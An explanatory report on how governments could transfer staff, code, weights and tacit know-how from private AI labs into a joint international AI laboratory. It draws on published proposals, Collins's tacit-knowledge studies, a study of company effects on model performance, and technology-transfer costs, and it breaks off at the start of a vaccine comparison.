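# Moving know-how and staff from private AI labs into a joint international laboratory

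## Proposals for a joint AI laboratory and what it would need from private labs

A joint AI laboratory is an organization that several governments create and oversee to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Today's leading AI models come from private labs, which are companies or divisions of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments move some or all of this work into a shared institution. They cite as precedents CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, the fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France; and Intelsat, the treaty organization that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Unlike advanced AI today, however, particle physics was not concentrated in a few companies when CERN was founded.

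Some of the plans go further and would make the joint laboratory the only place where anyone may build advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give an early version of the argument in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people do.) Many schemes for regulating AI check a system only after its developer has finished it. But a model might develop dangerous abilities during training, so someone needs the power to stop it, and they think this requires one central facility and a ban on comparable work elsewhere. This last step is weak, because an inspector inside a private lab could also stop training if the law allowed it.

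The philosopher William MacAskill gives a better argument for a monopoly in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A project with no close competitor could slow down, or pause for a few months at a time, while AI systems were speeding up AI research. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses, and it would have fewer sets of models to protect from theft. MacAskill also lists drawbacks: more bureaucracy, less innovation, and a single institution whose power someone might abuse. He calls his support for an international project tentative.

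A monopoly also makes it more important to transfer know-how and staff successfully. If a joint laboratory competed with private labs and never learned their methods, the private labs would still have them, and the world would have lost some public money. If the law instead ended large private training runs on the day the joint laboratory opened, nobody would still be practicing the methods it had failed to take over. The ban would also be a strong recruiting tool, because engineers who wanted to train the largest models would have only one possible employer.

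### What a joint laboratory would need, and four ways to get it

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training recipe is the data mixture, settings, schedule and sequence of steps used to produce a particular model. Tacit know-how is what people can do but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of it.

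Some of a private lab's assets are easier to transfer than others. A government can buy chips, and anyone with access can copy a file of weights. A training recipe can be transferred if somebody recorded it properly. Tacit know-how moves with people, and perhaps only with groups who keep working together. The capability loss is the gap between what the private lab could do before a transfer and what the joint laboratory can do after it, measured in results, time or compute.

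Governments have four main routes. Under licensing, they buy the right to use a company's weights, code or methods, and the company continues to exist. Under secondment, a private lab lends staff for a fixed term and keeps their posts open. A merger combines two or more labs into one organization with one management. Under compulsory acquisition, a state takes a company or its assets by law, normally with compensation.

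A fifth option is to advertise jobs and see who applies. It hardly counts as a transfer, because people arrive one at a time and their old employer keeps the code, the weights and its legal claim to its trade secrets. Even so, most of the published plans depend on it.

### What the proposals contain on staff and know-how

MAGIC is the most sweeping of these proposals. Its member states would outlaw any training run above a set amount of compute outside the consortium's own facility. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and expected cloud-computing companies to enforce it, since those companies already track the size of the jobs they run. They write that the facility would "attract top global talent" with resources that nobody else has, leading-edge research, prestige and money. *Taking control*, a policy paper also from 2023, describes the same consortium and covers staffing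 even more briefly, stating that it "would hire talented researchers from around the world."

Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that selectors weigh expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation. Scientists would work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring." They would sign non-disclosure agreements that carry a threat of prison, and non-compete clauses that bar them from similar AI projects once they leave. These terms would be unattractive to an engineer with a good job at a private lab. However, Hausenloy and colleagues see no need for everyone to move to a single site, and would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, though this would be somewhat less secure.

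The MAGIC paper contains nothing about the private labs' code, weights or recipes, or about what happens to their teams when the ban takes effect. This gap matters, even in a nine-page sketch, because the research plan depends on that know-how. The consortium is to begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, such as one at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Then it is to build systems that match existing capabilities and are provably safe. OpenAI owned GPT-4's weights and had not published them, so the first step requires a license, a seizure, or a team able to repeat the work from scratch. The paper does not specify which.

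A defender of MAGIC could argue that some capability loss is acceptable, or even welcome, because the consortium is meant to move away from the companies' methods. Hausenloy and colleagues do want to restrict today's "black-box" training and replace it with more interpretable designs, and the consortium's mandate is to build safely, not quickly. This argument works for the later stages of the plan, but it does not explain where the first models would come from.

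*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also centers on recruitment, but under nearly opposite conditions. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers," countries with real AI talent and resources but without the scale to keep up alone. The partnership would exclude the United States and China and would not ban anyone else from building AI, so it would have to win people away from private labs that remain open and pay very well. The memo says bridge powers "could 'call home' leading researchers if they had an inspiring vision", along with enough resources and an ethical path of development. The offer would include substantial salaries.

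The hope that a joint laboratory could attract leading researchers rests on a count by Abecassis and colleagues. They took the 100 most-cited Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning" in October 2025 and found that 87 of the researchers came from or worked in a country other than the United States and China. This is a weak measure of what the laboratory needs, because citations reward published work, while the relevant know-how is held largely by engineers whose employers do not let them publish it. Being born in Toronto or Paris is also not much evidence that somebody will leave San Francisco. Their other example may weaken their case. They note that Meta, despite having plenty of compute and data, appeared to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta could also pay, and if money and chips were not enough to assemble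 a team there, a new intergovernmental body has to explain why its vision would be.

A footnote to the memo comes closer to proposing a transfer of staff. Writing about CERN's system of proportional contributions, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that member states could contribute talent "in calibrated amounts," as they might contribute funding, compute infrastructure or data. That sounds like secondment, but they don't specify how long staff would stay, whether they would have a post to return to, or which employers would lend them.

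Abecassis and colleagues are more definite about intellectual property. They write that any agreement "must both protect existing IP and make provision for sharing collaboratively-developed IP," and that frontier AI development "relies primarily on trade secrets rather than patents." A patent owner can license an invention that is already publicly described, but a trade secret is valuable because outsiders don't know it. The memo foresees that some companies may share data through preferential access or licensing, but it contains no plan to obtain a private lab's code or methods. The laboratory's members would develop their own, with help from new algorithmic ideas. The memo points to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as developers that got fairly near the frontier for less money.

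MacAskill's plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI," avoids most of the problem of moving staff and know-how by leaving the teams where they are. According to his Forethought note, the project would contract development out "to one or more companies (e.g. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind)" and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly so that companies want the work. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the votes but could not choose the company alone, because the choice counts as a major decision and would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

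Staff come up only as a reason for Washington to prefer an international project to a national one. An international project would help with "recruitment of the very best domestic talent," who "might be reluctant to work for a government project," and would give access to foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate. There is also the threat that other countries could ban their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States.

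MacAskill's draft treaty gives Intelsat for AGI ownership of the "intellectual property of work done by Intelsat for AGI", including models, and a major decision could transfer the rights to a private company. It has no provision for the contractor's earlier weights, code and training recipe, or for the staff of labs that lose the contract. Those labs could train above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to verify that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Contracting out therefore postpones the question of transfer until the members want to change contractor or run the work themselves. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so a missing clause may not be significant.

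*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has the least detail on what a joint laboratory would need from private labs. Its three phases are national measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing, and then work on the science of powerful AI under human control. The executive summary does not mention staff, code or weights. In the discussion below it, a reader suggests that the industry might be persuaded if a body called GUARD could sell stock and subscriptions, as companies do, which implies that companies would need some reason to hand things over.

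ControlAI's present campaign is about prohibition. *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that individual countries ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, ban precursors such as automated AI research, and require companies to show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. It also proposes a "licensing system," in which a license is a state permit to operate rather than a purchased right to use a company's methods.

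None of the MAGIC paper, the Oxford memo and MacAskill's note provides for merging private labs or taking them over by law. This omission is odd in the MAGIC paper, which proposes making the central business of several very valuable companies illegal but does not discuss compensation, or whether a state that goes that far might as well acquire the companies and keep their teams.

### How things stand in December 2026

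No joint laboratory with a monopoly exists, and press reports show no governments negotiating to create one. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the support of the European Commission. The Élysée's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), presents it as a public-private venture. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers by working on frontier models, and that it will start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

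On the definition used here, EFAI's laboratory would be a joint laboratory, since several governments are creating and would own it. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states will form a consortium to pool computing capacity, and the consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company. That company will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide up the computing time. The founders still have to appoint its leadership and set up both legal entities. They have not settled the terms on which others may use its results or models.

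EFAI will hire its own staff, as MAGIC would have, and there is no sign that it will take over a team, code base or recipe from a private lab. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, its industrial partners, the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a German retail group, have pledged more than €800 million over five years in money, computing capacity and engineering help. The research is meant to go beyond today's language models to models of the physical world and tools for scientific discovery, where the private labs' recipes may be less useful.

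It is also too small to compete directly for now. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night. That is a little under half the number that Abecassis and colleagues give for the German supercomputer JUPITER. The whole first phase would have a little over €1 billion in resources, while Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost about $2.8 billion in 2027. They warn that the method behind such figures has serious limitations, but the conclusion would hold even if their estimate were far off.

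Other governments have been discussing oversight, which is not a step toward a shared laboratory and requires much less from private labs, because inspectors can work without moving a lab's staff or code. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 9 November, Canada announced it had joined France, Norway, the Netherlands and others in a "Paris call for AI safety and security." The ten companies that signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to some independent testing of their models, early warnings, and shutting systems down when things go wrong (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The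 declaration is non-binding (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

The companies' own joint project is a standards body, not a laboratory. In mid-September OpenAI said that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It is modeled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

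李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, describes the plans in more detail. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's own testing center. It did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models. The companies had first wanted a joint framework with the government. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected, and officials then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

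These plans do not include SAFA training a model, pooling the companies' researchers or showing one company another's methods. An auditor might learn that a model fails a safety test without learning how to train one. The three companies hoped to launch SAFA at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and press reports up to early December do not show that they have.

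## What a lab knows, and how much of it is written down

A joint laboratory would have to train new models itself, so its planners need to know what a private lab uses for that job and what form each thing takes. Private labs publish little about how they work, so any inventory is partly guesswork, but a rough one looks like this:

| What the lab has | How it could move | What is likely to go missing |
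|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the file | Almost nothing, but the file does not explain how to train a better model |
| Code | Copy | The reasons for odd choices, and the in-house tools the code relies on |
| Training data | Copy, if contracts allow a new user | Which sources the lab tried and dropped |
| Training recipes | Copy the settings, teach the rest | When to depart from the plan |
| Logs of failed runs | Copy, if the lab kept them | The explanation, if nobody wrote one |
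| Cluster operations | Teach, on the machines themselves | Habits that fit one particular set of hardware |
| Supplier relations | Transfer the contracts, if the supplier agrees | Goodwill, and a place in the queue |
| Individual skill | Teach slowly, or hire the person | Whatever the person never thinks to mention |
| Team routines | Move the group together | Who checks whose work, and who can stop a run |

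Model weights are the easiest thing to transfer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Code is just as easy to copy, but training code is written for particular chips and a particular network between them, so a joint laboratory with a different cluster would have to change it.

A written recipe describes a training run that worked. The next run is normally bigger and goes wrong in new ways, so the engineers have to improvise. Logs of failed runs are therefore probably more useful than they look. An engineer who knows that a certain setting ruined a large run can avoid repeating the mistake, and companies have no reason to publish their failures. But a log may show only that the model's error shot up on a certain day. If the team worked out why in a meeting and nobody took notes, only the people who were there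 know the reason.

### Polanyi and the three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea that skilled people can't write down everything they know goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can recognize a friend's face or ride a bicycle, but very few could explain how.

The term "tacit knowledge" is too broad to be much use to someone planning a transfer, because it covers both what nobody could put into words and what nobody has got round to writing down. Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people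 pick it up by taking part in the group's life.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of that book, Collins explained what it would take to make each kind explicit. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason." Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. It can be made explicit a bit at a time. He thinks somatic knowledge could also become explicit in principle, but he doesn't foresee this for collective knowledge. In one of his examples, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

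An AI lab must be full of relational knowledge. An engineer may know that a certain wobble in the error curve means a run is about to fail, and never have said so because everyone on the team knows it too. Somatic knowledge probably matters much less to people who work at keyboards. Collective knowledge is harder to dismiss, because deciding which of fifty proposed experiments should get the chips, or whether a result is solid enough to build the next model on, looks a lot like the baker's problem.

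A newcomer can't tell which kind of knowledge is missing. Collins points out that relational knowledge feels just like the other kinds until somebody makes it explicit, and that people acquire it the same way, through contact with someone who has it. So a planner can't know in advance how much of the gap better documents would close.

### Who managed to copy the TEA laser

Collins began with a study of physicists. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure of the gas. Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, the "transversely excited atmospheric" or TEA laser. The machine was fairly small, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anybody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

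In the summer of 1971 Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser was a good case to study because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged people with one that had a working laser. Of the twelve such links Collins counted, four involved somebody moving for a longer period, such as a visiting fellow or a student on a placement, and the other eight relied on visits and calls. Every laboratory that taught another had built the laser itself.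 Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one failed. Personal contact didn't guarantee success, and in *Changing Order* (1985) Collins wrote that a learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact and that some never succeeded at all.

The reasons for the failures were often mundane. Collins described one in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A physicist with only the circuit diagram, which was correct, would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance would stop the laser from working. A physicist who had seen a working model would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

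With the electrodes, the experts passed on too much, because they didn't know themselves which details mattered. The laboratory that developed the electrodes shared the equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that more cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

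Some of the scientists also held back information. British universities saw each other as competitors, and a common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said that he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The same could happen if a lab were taken over against the wishes of its staff. A court can order a company to hand over its files, and perhaps to answer questions, but it can't do much to make an engineer volunteer what nobody has asked about.

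The study is a warning to any government that counts on collecting documents, as the Allies did on a large scale in Germany after 1945. Its relevance to software is less clear. A joint laboratory can make an exact copy of a private lab's code, which nobody could do with the Canadian laser, and copying code carries no risk of misplacing a part such as a capacitor. Collins now says that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that someone could have written it down. An exact copy should therefore help a great deal while the laboratory trains the same model on the same kind of cluster. Once it wants a larger model or has to use other chips, its engineers need to know which details matter, and they can't learn that from the code.

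Even willing experts can take a long time to pass on a skill. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how long a crystal rings after it is struck. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value, and the Glasgow group kept failing into 1999. That June, after another week with the same Russian colleague, they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

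Transferring one measurement, on a crystal a few centimeters long, from Russian to Glasgow physicists took three one-week visits over about a year, even though the two groups liked each other. The first visits convinced the Glasgow physicists that the Russian results were real before they could reproduce them, and this kept them going through months of bad readings. A joint laboratory would have a similar advantage over the original inventors, because it would know that the private lab's recipe had worked.

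### How much of a model's performance belongs to the company

None of this shows how much know-how is worth in AI. If performance depended only on buying enough chips, a joint laboratory could lose most of that know-how without much harm. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much the company contributes to a model's performance, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

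Their yardstick was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They normalized the scores to correct for random guessing and then fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. It is useful because a score can't exceed 100%, so equal improvements in a model add fewer points near the top. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, over three periods of roughly equal size. The company effect is what a developer gains beyond what its compute and the release date predict. Mertens and colleagues estimated it separately for ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, relative to a group of small developers. The remainder is specific to a single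 model.

Mertens and colleagues then found that, across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, company effects for about 14%, and shared progress for about 7%, leaving a remainder of 47%. Their main finding for company effects is 14–18%, but the figure reached 34% in one of the smaller samples made up only of major developers.

At the frontier, they found that compute mattered far more. The best model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's, which they summarize as 80–90%. Training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold between the two. Based on the fitted slope, that growth alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its size and developer would predict.

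Results also vary widely within each company. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period.

#### A worked example

Suppose a private lab's model has a normalized score of 60%, and a tenfold advantage in efficiency is lost in the transfer. The odds are 60 to 40, so the log-odds are ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Losing a tenfold advantage is like training with a tenth of the compute, which lowers the log-odds by 0.79, to −0.38. That converts back to a score of 1/(1 + e^0.38), or about 40%. The joint laboratory would spend the same amount on training and get a model that scores about 20 points lower.

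The example's tenfold loss is realistic. The study's formula converts a company effect into compute by dividing it by the slope and raising ten to the result. This puts OpenAI at about 10 times the efficiency of small developers, Anthropic at about 9 and xAI at about 13. To make up a tenfold loss with hardware alone, the laboratory would need ten times the compute. If cost rises in proportion, a leading run would cost $28 billion instead of the Oxford memo's $2.8 billion. The tenfold larger runs in MacAskill's plan would only cancel the loss.

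The 20-point drop may be an overestimate. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all, the slope fell to 0.47. With that slope, the same loss takes the model from 60% to about 48%. A joint laboratory would train large models, so this estimate may be the better guide, though it rests on far fewer cases.

The company figures are also very uncertain. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so a conventional 95% range runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are no more precise. In the full sample, none of these three effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. Microsoft and Nvidia have the clearest advantages, at around 60-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found weak signs that developers of smaller models tend to be more efficient.

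#### Why "80–90% compute" doesn't settle the matter

Compute explains so much in the frontier result because the amount of compute varied so much. If two labs train with the same amount, compute explains none of the difference between their models. A joint laboratory would presumably start with about as much compute as the leading companies have, so any difference between its models and theirs would depend on the other terms in the equation. The result therefore doesn't show that know-how accounts for only the last 10 or 20%, or that a government with enough chips need not worry about the staff.

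The compute term also reflects some know-how. Keeping a very large cluster running for months takes skilled people, and a lab without them would never complete a run of that size. In the regression, that lack of skill would look like a shortage of compute.

A company effect could, however, come from things other than tacit know-how. Mertens and colleagues suggest fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models (existing models that help to train new ones) or engineering excellence as possible sources. Datasets and teacher models are files, and a fine-tuning strategy is at least partly written down. Transferring them might preserve a good part of the advantage even if few of the engineers moved. The compute figure also covers only the training that went into the finished model, not the earlier experiments. A company that used a lot of compute to find a good training recipe would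 therefore look efficient, and a joint laboratory could gain a lot by copying that recipe.

The data also stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models because they had no figures for the compute they use while reasoning. When they included them, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates from a single website, although the main patterns held without them. The study also relies mainly on one benchmark. On a second, a set of difficult mathematics problems, company effects played a somewhat larger role and the spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold.

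That spread may matter more to a planner than the company effects do. Part of it is deliberate, since companies also train specialized models that are not meant to do well on a general test. But if a company with its staff and code intact can produce models that far apart, then a single run at a new laboratory, good or bad, is weak evidence of whether the transfer worked. Planners who test the transfer with reproduction runs will need several.

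### Recovering what the documents leave out

If much of the missing knowledge is relational, software might be able to recover it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperRepro, a system in which AI agents read a machine-learning paper and write working code for its method. The agents first collect code from related papers and assemble a draft. They then repeatedly run the draft, compare the results with those in the original paper, and repair it. They can also consult lessons that the system gathered by reproducing other papers.

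Li and colleagues tested the agents on 40 recent papers across ten tasks in recommendation systems, time-series analysis and graph learning. For each paper, they compared the results of the agents' code with those of the official code. The average gap was 10.04%, against about 35% for the best earlier system. Gaps by task ranged from 3.27% on long-term forecasting to 25.44% on anomaly detection.

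They also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Without the step of running and repairing the code, the gap rose from about 10% to about 50%. Without the store of lessons, it rose to between 37% and 39%. So the agents needed trial and error as well as reading, much as the laser builders did, but they didn't have to visit anybody.

This is somewhat encouraging for a joint laboratory. The models in the test were small, so the agents could run them repeatedly until the numbers matched. Nobody can do that with a training run that costs billions. The laboratory could rehearse at small scale, but some problems only appear at full size. The agents also relied heavily on public code. In the recommendation and time-series tasks, over 70% of the first draft came from related papers, and the leading private labs don't publish their equivalents. But a joint laboratory that had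 obtained a private lab's whole code base would start with far more than a paper, and might find the job easier than PaperRepro did.

Li and colleagues use Collins's three terms but define them by how an agent can recover the knowledge. Decisions the agent can settle by running the code count as somatic, and decisions it can settle by comparing many papers count as collective. Collins would probably call most of this relational, since the agents ended up writing it down. The result is decent evidence that a lot of the unwritten knowledge in machine learning can be recovered in these ways. It is little evidence about the judgment Collins means when he talks about the baker, because the agents never had to decide which method was worth building.

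### When AI agents write the code

The private labs' working habits are changing in a way that could make transfers easier. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The second figure deserves more caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

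An engineer who directs an AI agent has to type what he wants, and the agent's commands, error messages and failed attempts are text as well. If the company keeps these sessions, it has a record of work that used to happen in somebody's head and leave behind only the code and perhaps a few comments. The most valuable part may be the corrections. When an engineer tells an agent to stop because a certain approach always breaks on large runs, he is writing down relational knowledge that he might never have thought to put in a manual.

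There is some evidence that such records can teach people. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which tutors replied to children's mistakes in mathematics. A language model analyzed expert teachers' replies and wrote out the steps they seemed to follow. Novices who received these steps got closer to the experts' level than novices who received a guide based on interviews with expert tutors. This puts Polanyi's point to practical use, since the experts' behavior revealed more than their explanations did. But a reply to a child is a few lines of text, so the record contained everything the tutor did. A decision to abandon a training run may follow two weeks of watching graphs and talking to colleagues, and only the decision gets written down.

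The other approach is to have an AI agent question the staff. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, report that their agent recovered all the knowledge it was looking for in 94.9% of 864 trials, sometimes without reaching the one real specialist. However, the employees were also language models, and the knowledge was a description of a data table. Simulated employees don't worry about their jobs or wait to be asked the right question, so the result doesn't show how a private lab's engineers would behave after a takeover.

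The larger doubt is whether agents have taken over the work that was hard to transfer. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities." Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

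These are only two papers, but they fit the labs' own descriptions. Agents are getting good at the part of the job that could already be transferred through exact copying and patient debugging. People still choose the problems and judge the answers, which is the part closest to Collins's collective knowledge. When agents write the code, there may be nobody on the staff who fully understands it. A joint laboratory that takes over such code without the model that wrote it, or a comparable one, could find it harder to work with than code written by people, so the right to use the private lab's coding agents belongs on the inventory along with the code.

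AI-written code probably makes a private lab's relational knowledge easier to move, perhaps much easier, provided that the company keeps its session records and somebody has the right to read them. Companies have reasons to delete old records, which cost money to store and can be embarrassing in court. A government that might want these records in a few years would have to ask companies to keep them now, long before it had decided whether to build a joint laboratory.

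## Licensing and contracting, which leave private teams in place

Leaving a private team in place is the surest way to keep its know-how intact. A joint laboratory can license what a private lab has made or hire the company to do the work, and in both cases the engineers keep their colleagues and working habits. But their know-how may never reach the joint laboratory, which would then have to keep paying the company for it.

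### Three kinds of deal

A license for the weights alone is the quickest arrangement. The company and the joint laboratory agree on a price and a list of permitted uses, and the company hands over the weights file with the software that runs it. The laboratory loads the model onto its own chips and checks that it scores as promised. If the license allows, the laboratory can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further for a particular purpose. This might all take a few weeks. The company is probably already working on its next model. It keeps its training code, data, recipe and staff, so the laboratory has to go back to the company when it wants a better model.

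A license for a company's model should state whether the laboratory may train its own models on that model's outputs. AI companies normally forbid customers to build competing models this way. With permission, the laboratory could train its own models to imitate the licensed one.

A fuller license covers the weights, code and recipe, and the company's engineers teach the laboratory's staff to use them. The two sides would first sign a confidentiality agreement so that the laboratory's engineers can see enough to decide whether they want the deal. After signing the main contract, the company copies over its code and records. Both teams adapt the code to the laboratory's cluster, train a small model, and compare it with one the company trained earlier. They repeat this at larger sizes. The company's engineers lead the first full-size run, then watch the laboratory's engineers lead the next.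 The company keeps its staff, its ownership of the methods, and anything it invents after an agreed date.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement with separate terms for models and for know-how. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products were to last until 2032. Its rights to the confidential methods used to develop them were to end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first.

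In the third arrangement, governments own the laboratory and a contractor runs it. The governments pay for the site and chips, own the models and records, and set the contractor's goals and budget. The contractor hires and manages the staff. When the contract ends, the governments can appoint another company, which normally keeps most of the staff. The old contractor retains what its managers learned and any methods it brought but did not sell. MacAskill's plan to contract out development is similar, since the project would own the resulting models.

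### What it costs to teach another organization

In *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), the economist David Teece measured the cost of getting a manufacturing process working in another country. He added up the value of the resources companies used for engineering before and during construction, and for training and fault-finding while the new plant started up. He left out the cost of the plant itself.

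The figures usually quoted from his paper cover 26 projects in chemicals, oil refining and machinery. Transfer averaged 19% of a project's total cost, ranging from 2% to 59%. It tended to cost less if the supplier had already set up the process elsewhere, if the technology was older and more firms used something similar, and if the receiving firm had more manufacturing experience.

All these factors would make transferring know-how to a joint AI laboratory more expensive than most transfers. No private lab has taught a government body to train a leading model, the methods are new, and only a few companies know them. The laboratory would also have no experience as an organization, although some of its staff might.

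If the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a leading training run in 2027 covered everything except the transfer, the transfer would add about $660 million at Teece's average. At the top of his range it would add about $4 billion, more than the run itself. The analogy with chemical plants is loose, but it suggests that a government should budget for teaching as a large, separate item.

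Companies pay more to transfer technology faster. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, Teece's companion paper from the same year, estimated the added cost from 20 projects. Speeding up a transfer raised its cost more when nobody had used the technology commercially before, and when the project was large.

If governments buy only documents to save money, the difficult work will probably stay with the seller. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information sticky when it is expensive to acquire, move and use in a new place. He argues that if one site holds all the sticky information a problem requires, people will solve the problem there, other things being equal. A joint laboratory with a private lab's code but little of its experience would keep sending its hard questions back to the company.

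### Two vaccines, with and without the inventor's help

During the COVID-19 pandemic, one public program tried to make a vaccine without help from the companies that had invented it, and another had the inventor's full support.

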